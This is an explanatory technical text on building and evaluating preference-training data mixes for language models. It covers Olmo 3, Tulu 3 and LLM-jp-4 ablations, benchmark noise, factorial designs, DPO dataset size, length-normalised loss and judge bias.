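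HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval 2 rank the 11 preference-trained models in the same order, although one tests programming and the other tests chat. Independent random errors would almost never produce this agreement. Some property of the models' answers that affects both scores, such as length or format, probably changed from run to run.

The score on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, rose from 17.0 to 18.0 with extra code. If the model had really become that much worse at programming, this score should have fallen too. A model that writes a correct function in the wrong format could lose many points on one test and few on the other. Ettinger and colleagues do not identify the cause. The quickest way to find it would be to read the failed HumanEval+ answers.

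The advice depends on whether a developer cares mainly about exam questions and maths or is building a chatbot. On the other seven benchmarks, the mix with extra chat comes last and the mix without chat comes second, only just behind the one without maths. That doesn't justify removing chat, since AlpacaEval 2 is the only one of the nine benchmarks that tests it.

The subject of the prompts does not reliably predict which skill improves. The MATH score rose from 56.2 to 67.3 with the base mix, to 67.2 without any maths prompts, and to 66.4 with extra maths. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 13.8 to 17.0 with the base mix and to 17.7 without code. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the difference between two responses need not match the subject of their prompt. For example, two answers to a programming question may differ mainly in how clearly they explain the code, and two answers to a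 general question may differ in how carefully they reason.

None of the nine benchmarks measures safety, so the table shows how removing safety prompts affects other skills, but not whether the model will still refuse dangerous requests. Each subject in the dataset needs at least one test of its own. Otherwise, under this procedure, it will appear valuable only when it helps with something else that is tested.

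Ettinger and colleagues report that their hand-made mixes beat the uniform one, though they don't give the scores. In the final dataset of 259,922 prompts, instruction following and code each make up 16 per cent, science 13, chat 12, and maths and safety 10 each. WildChat fell to 12 per cent, perhaps partly because the length filter removed many chat pairs. Maths stayed in the mix even though removing it had done no harm.

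### How large a difference is real

A model's benchmark score varies slightly from run to run because the model samples its answers at random. To measure this variation, Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each benchmark. The standard deviation was 1.5 points for GPQA, 1.2 for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval and under 0.6 for the others.

If these errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.25 points for the nine-benchmark average and about 0.36 for the difference between two mixes. The mix without maths beat the base mix by 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The mix without code lost by 0.7, or about two standard deviations, which is borderline. HumanEval+ has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so random sampling of answers can't explain a fall of 17 points.

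Random variation in training might explain the large drops, however. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, because the order of the pairs differs and small numerical differences grow. If some runs produced models that answer in a format HumanEval+ rejects, the table would look much as it does, with a few large drops on the same two benchmarks. The table has only one result per mix, so it can't separate this explanation from a real effect of the subjects.

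The check that takes the least compute is to train the base mix three times with different random seeds. Two extra runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but they would show whether HumanEval+ can drop by 17 points with no change in the data. The extra-code mix is also worth training a second time because its result is so surprising.

When the best-scoring of many mixes is chosen, its score tends to overstate its quality. If nine mixes were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Test sampling alone would account for about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. This matters when the candidates score close together, as in the development of Tulu 3, where the average scores of the candidate mixes ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3.

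Lambert and colleagues guarded against overfitting to their benchmarks by dividing them into two groups. They used the development group to choose data and settings, and did not look at scores on the unseen group until they had finished. For programming, HumanEval was in the development group and BigCodeBench in the unseen one. MATH and IFEval also had unseen counterparts. The safety tests had none, so the team could not check them for overfitting in this way.

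### Changing several subjects at once

Removing one subject at a time doesn't show how subjects interact. For example, if the miscellaneous and instruction-following prompts both teach the model to keep to a requested format, removing either group alone might do little harm, but removing both might do a lot.

Olmo 3's results suggest that the subject effects don't add up. Compared with the base mix, the changes in the average from the seven removals sum to −16.6 points. But removing every subject at once would mean no preference training, which would lose only the 4.2 points that the base mix added to the SFT model. Either the subjects interact strongly, or several of the drops have the same cause, such as the change that affected HumanEval+.

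A *fractional factorial design* changes several subjects in each run. The smallest useful example tests three subjects in four runs.

| Run | Code | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | raised | normal | normal |
| 2 | normal | raised | normal |
| 3 | normal | normal | raised |
| 4 | raised | raised | raised |

The estimated effect of code is the average of runs 1 and 4 minus the average of runs 2 and 3. Maths is raised in one run of each pair, and so is chat, so their separate effects cancel out. However, an interaction between maths and chat would look like an effect of code, because the two are either both normal or both raised in runs 1 and 4, while exactly one of them is raised in runs 2 and 3. Larger designs remove this ambiguity.

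Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used such designs to choose text for a family of Japanese language models. They tested five changes to the pre-training data in eight runs. In a design this small, an interaction between two changes can be mistaken for the effect of a single change, but they accepted this because they expected interactions to be small. They then tested eight sources for a later stage in 16 runs. The larger design separates the effect of each source from interactions between two sources, although different interactions can still be mistaken for one another.

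These designs use each run more efficiently. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between repeated runs. Removing eight subjects one at a time takes nine runs, and each estimated effect is the difference between two single runs, with a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{1 + 1} \approx 1.41\,s$$

In the 16-run design, every run helps to estimate every effect. Each effect is the difference between two averages of eight runs, so its standard deviation is

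$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}} = 0.5\,s$$

To get the same precision by removing one subject at a time, the developer would have to do each of the nine runs eight times, for a total of 72 runs.

Small designs still leave much uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested five changes in eight runs, which left only two runs' worth of information for estimating the noise. One change had an estimated effect larger than the unexplained variation, but its p-value was 0.19, so the result could easily be chance. Only the addition of a maths corpus met the criteria they had set in advance, and only on one of two test suites.

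They did not apply the method to preference pairs. A developer could do so by giving each of eight subjects two levels, such as half and double its share in the base mix, and rescaling every mix to 100,000 pairs. With rescaling, raising one subject's share always lowers the others a little, so the estimates describe relative shares. This would take 16 runs, five more than Olmo 3's base, removal and upsampling runs combined.

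### Dataset size and learning rate

More pairs do not always produce a better model, even when every pair is new. Ettinger and colleagues trained models on different numbers of delta pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a maths competition, were still improving when the other two began to decline.

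The best size therefore depends on which skills matter most. Stopping at 100,000 pairs would favour chat and logic puzzles, while adding more would favour competition maths. Initial experiments with pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 showed similar trends.

The peak at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs comes from one kind of pair and one set of training settings, so it is not a general limit. The final seven-billion-parameter model trained on 260,000 pairs. The learning rate matters as much as the number of pairs, because a higher rate moves the model further with each batch. Ettinger and colleagues swept the two together to control the total amount of optimisation. They used a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the model trained on 260,000 pairs, but $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and only 150,000 pairs for the reasoning model of the same size.

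Comparisons between mixes can also depend on dataset size. Suppose the model learns quickly from one mix and performs best at 70,000 pairs, while with another it performs best at 100,000. A test at 100,000 pairs will favour the slower mix, even if the faster one gives better results at its best size. Training on each of the final two or three mixes at two sizes is enough to catch most such cases.

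The developer usually has to train a separate model for each dataset size rather than save checkpoints from one long run. In Olmo 3's DPO runs, the learning rate fell linearly to almost zero by the end. A checkpoint saved after 100,000 of 250,000 pairs hasn't had the final steps at a low learning rate, so it may look worse than a model whose full run was 100,000 pairs.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in pre-training by keeping the learning rate constant and, whenever they wanted a finished model, starting a short side branch in which the rate fell. In principle, the same method would reduce the compute needed for a DPO size sweep. They used a related schedule for DPO, but only for a single planned length.

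Response length can also change how much each subject counts, because ordinary DPO sums over tokens. Olmo 3 instead used a length-normalised loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\ln \rho_c - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\ln \rho_r\right)$$

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.05 and lowered that of every token in the rejected one by 0.05. With ordinary DPO and $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair of 100-token chat answers has a gap of 1 and a weight of 0.27, while a pair of 500-token maths answers has a gap of 5 and a weight of 0.007. The maths pairs therefore have more influence than the chat pairs at the start of training, but almost none later. With the normalised loss and Olmo 3's $\beta$ of 5, both pairs have a gap of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38, so equal numbers of chat and maths pairs have more nearly equal influence.

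### Comparing whole datasets

A developer who starts from published datasets can test each one whole before splitting it up. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same models, with the same settings, on each of the five datasets they had audited. This table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, both trained on the same SFT data. The average covers 14 benchmarks, and ARC-C consists of school science questions.

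| Model and test | SFT | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: average | 50.1 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama: HumanEval+ | 43.3 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 42.5 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama: MATH | 12.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Llama: GSM8K | 76.2 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama: ARC-C | 55.0 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
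| Qwen: average | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen: HumanEval+ | 55.9 | 61.8 | 59.1 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen: ARC-C | 59.2 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 |

TuluDPO has the best average for both models, but it also has 25 times as many pairs as HelpSteer, and so 25 times as many training steps per pass. The comparison shows which dataset works best as published, but to find out which has the best mix, Djuhera and colleagues would have had to draw an equal number of pairs from each.

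Code-Preference-Pairs raised HumanEval+ scores by 7 points for Llama and nearly 10 for Qwen, while extra code in Olmo 3's preference data lowered the score by 17. The most likely reason is that the responses within each pair differ in different ways. The model learns to avoid the bugs added to Code-Preference-Pairs, whereas the responses in Olmo 3's pairs may differ in many ways besides correctness. A label such as "20 per cent code" doesn't describe these differences, so a developer who adds code to a mix should check them.

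The side effects depend on the model. Training on code alone lowered Llama's ARC-C score by 10 points and its scores on two commonsense tests by 6 to 7 points, but Qwen's ARC-C score hardly changed. Llama's average rose by only 0.1 points, because gains on HumanEval, HumanEval+ and TruthfulQA offset losses elsewhere. Qwen's average rose by 1.6 points, almost entirely because of the two programming tests. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss that the data changed Llama much more than Qwen.

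A subject's share of a dataset can also be a poor guide to how well the trained model does in that subject. Both models scored higher on MATH when trained on TuluDPO than on ORPO, even though TuluDPO has a smaller share of maths pairs. ORPO gave better results on GSM8K, which has easier problems. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number and quality of maths pairs may matter more than their share.

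### Building a mixture from several sources

Djuhera and colleagues used their audit to select pairs from all five datasets for a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs with high-quality prompts, useful task categories and reward-model scores consistent with the labels, and removed noisy or redundant ones. They found that filtering by prompt quality or reward scores alone was not enough.

UltraMix has about 191,000 pairs, 30 per cent fewer than TuluDPO, but it beat TuluDPO on key benchmarks. This is good evidence that careful selection can make up for a smaller dataset. It is weaker evidence about the best mix of subjects, because the two datasets also differ in their sources and the accuracy of their labels. Removing pairs with doubtful labels had already helped without any new sources. To isolate the effect of the subjects, a developer could apply the same filters to TuluDPO and draw an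 equal number of pairs from each dataset.

Tulu 3 tested its sources more separately, with one comparison of new and reused prompts and another of response sources. Including on-policy responses, which the model in training writes itself, worked better than taking every response from other models. On-policy responses contain the model's own typical mistakes, which another model's responses may lack. Olmo 3 later improved with responses mostly from other model families, so on-policy responses are not essential.

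Tulu 3 also tested *persona* prompts, which a language model writes while imagining a particular kind of user, such as a chemist or a schoolteacher. Persona pairs for instruction following improved that skill, but those for maths and code didn't improve theirs, so matching the subject of the prompt to the target skill was again not enough. One possible explanation is that a judge can easily check an instruction such as "use exactly three paragraphs" but may miss an error in a long calculation, though Tulu 3's results don't test this.

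Olmo 3 still uses persona prompts for maths and code, but with responses from different models. These prompts make up about 10 per cent of its preference prompts. A source that failed in one recipe may be useful in another if the developer replaces the responses.

Filters can change the mix of subjects without anyone intending it. For LLM-jp-4, each model wrote four responses to every prompt, and another model scored them from 1 to 10. Safety data had its own scale. For all other data, Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and the worst was at least 2 points lower. One Japanese maths source supplied 2,251 pairs for the eight-billion-parameter model at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. For the larger model, the numbers were 1,328, 750 and 324.

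A model that solves a problem every time produces no wrong answer to reject, so the filter probably removed more maths as the model got better at it. Dropping any one of these problems is sensible, since the model has little left to learn from it, but the finished dataset may contain much less maths than the developer planned. Safety makes up even less of the data, at 1,193 of 154,561 pairs for the smaller model. The developer should count the subjects again after every filter and draw more prompts where a share has fallen too far. Liu and colleagues do not report testing different preference mixes, so their recipe is an example of how to build a mix but doesn't show that its shares are the best.

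### Judges and later training stages

A language model that labels the training pairs should not also judge the test. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in one part of Olmo 3's preference data and also judged AlpacaEval 2. If GPT-4.1 is biased toward a particular style, a model trained on its labels will learn that style and score higher on the test for using it. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring their pairs with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and using GPT-5.4 to judge the finished models' conversations. Both judges come from the same company and may share some biases, so people should still read a sample of the answers.

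The ranking of mixes may also change if reinforcement learning follows DPO. In Olmo 3's reasoning model, some benefits of preference training lasted through reinforcement learning better than others. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the seven-billion-parameter model, once after SFT and once after DPO, and averaged the results over ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | GPQA |
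|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 45.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 50.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, models trained with DPO scored 7.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 2.7 points higher on ZebraLogic than models trained without it. After reinforcement learning, the advantage shrank to 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and disappeared on ZebraLogic. On GPQA it grew from 2.8 to 7.5 points, but GPQA is the noisiest of the benchmarks and each model was tested only once. A preference mix that leads because of its ZebraLogic score might therefore lose its lead after reinforcement learning, while a mix that improves skills the later stage doesn't train might keep it. However, these runs only compare training with and without DPO, not different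 preference mixes.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar change between earlier stages. They estimated the effect of their eight text sources on four test suites, before and after SFT. Of the 32 estimates, 11 changed sign. Adding science and engineering text had the largest positive effect of all on one suite before SFT and a slightly negative effect afterwards. Many of the other estimates were close to zero, where a change of sign means little.

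Testing every mix through reinforcement learning would take too much compute. For the ordinary version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on two DPO models, one with the best average score and one with a slightly lower average that gave better answers when the team tried it out. They chose between the resulting models by average score, answer length and further hands-on testing. When average scores tied, they gave more weight to benchmarks that don't reward longer answers.
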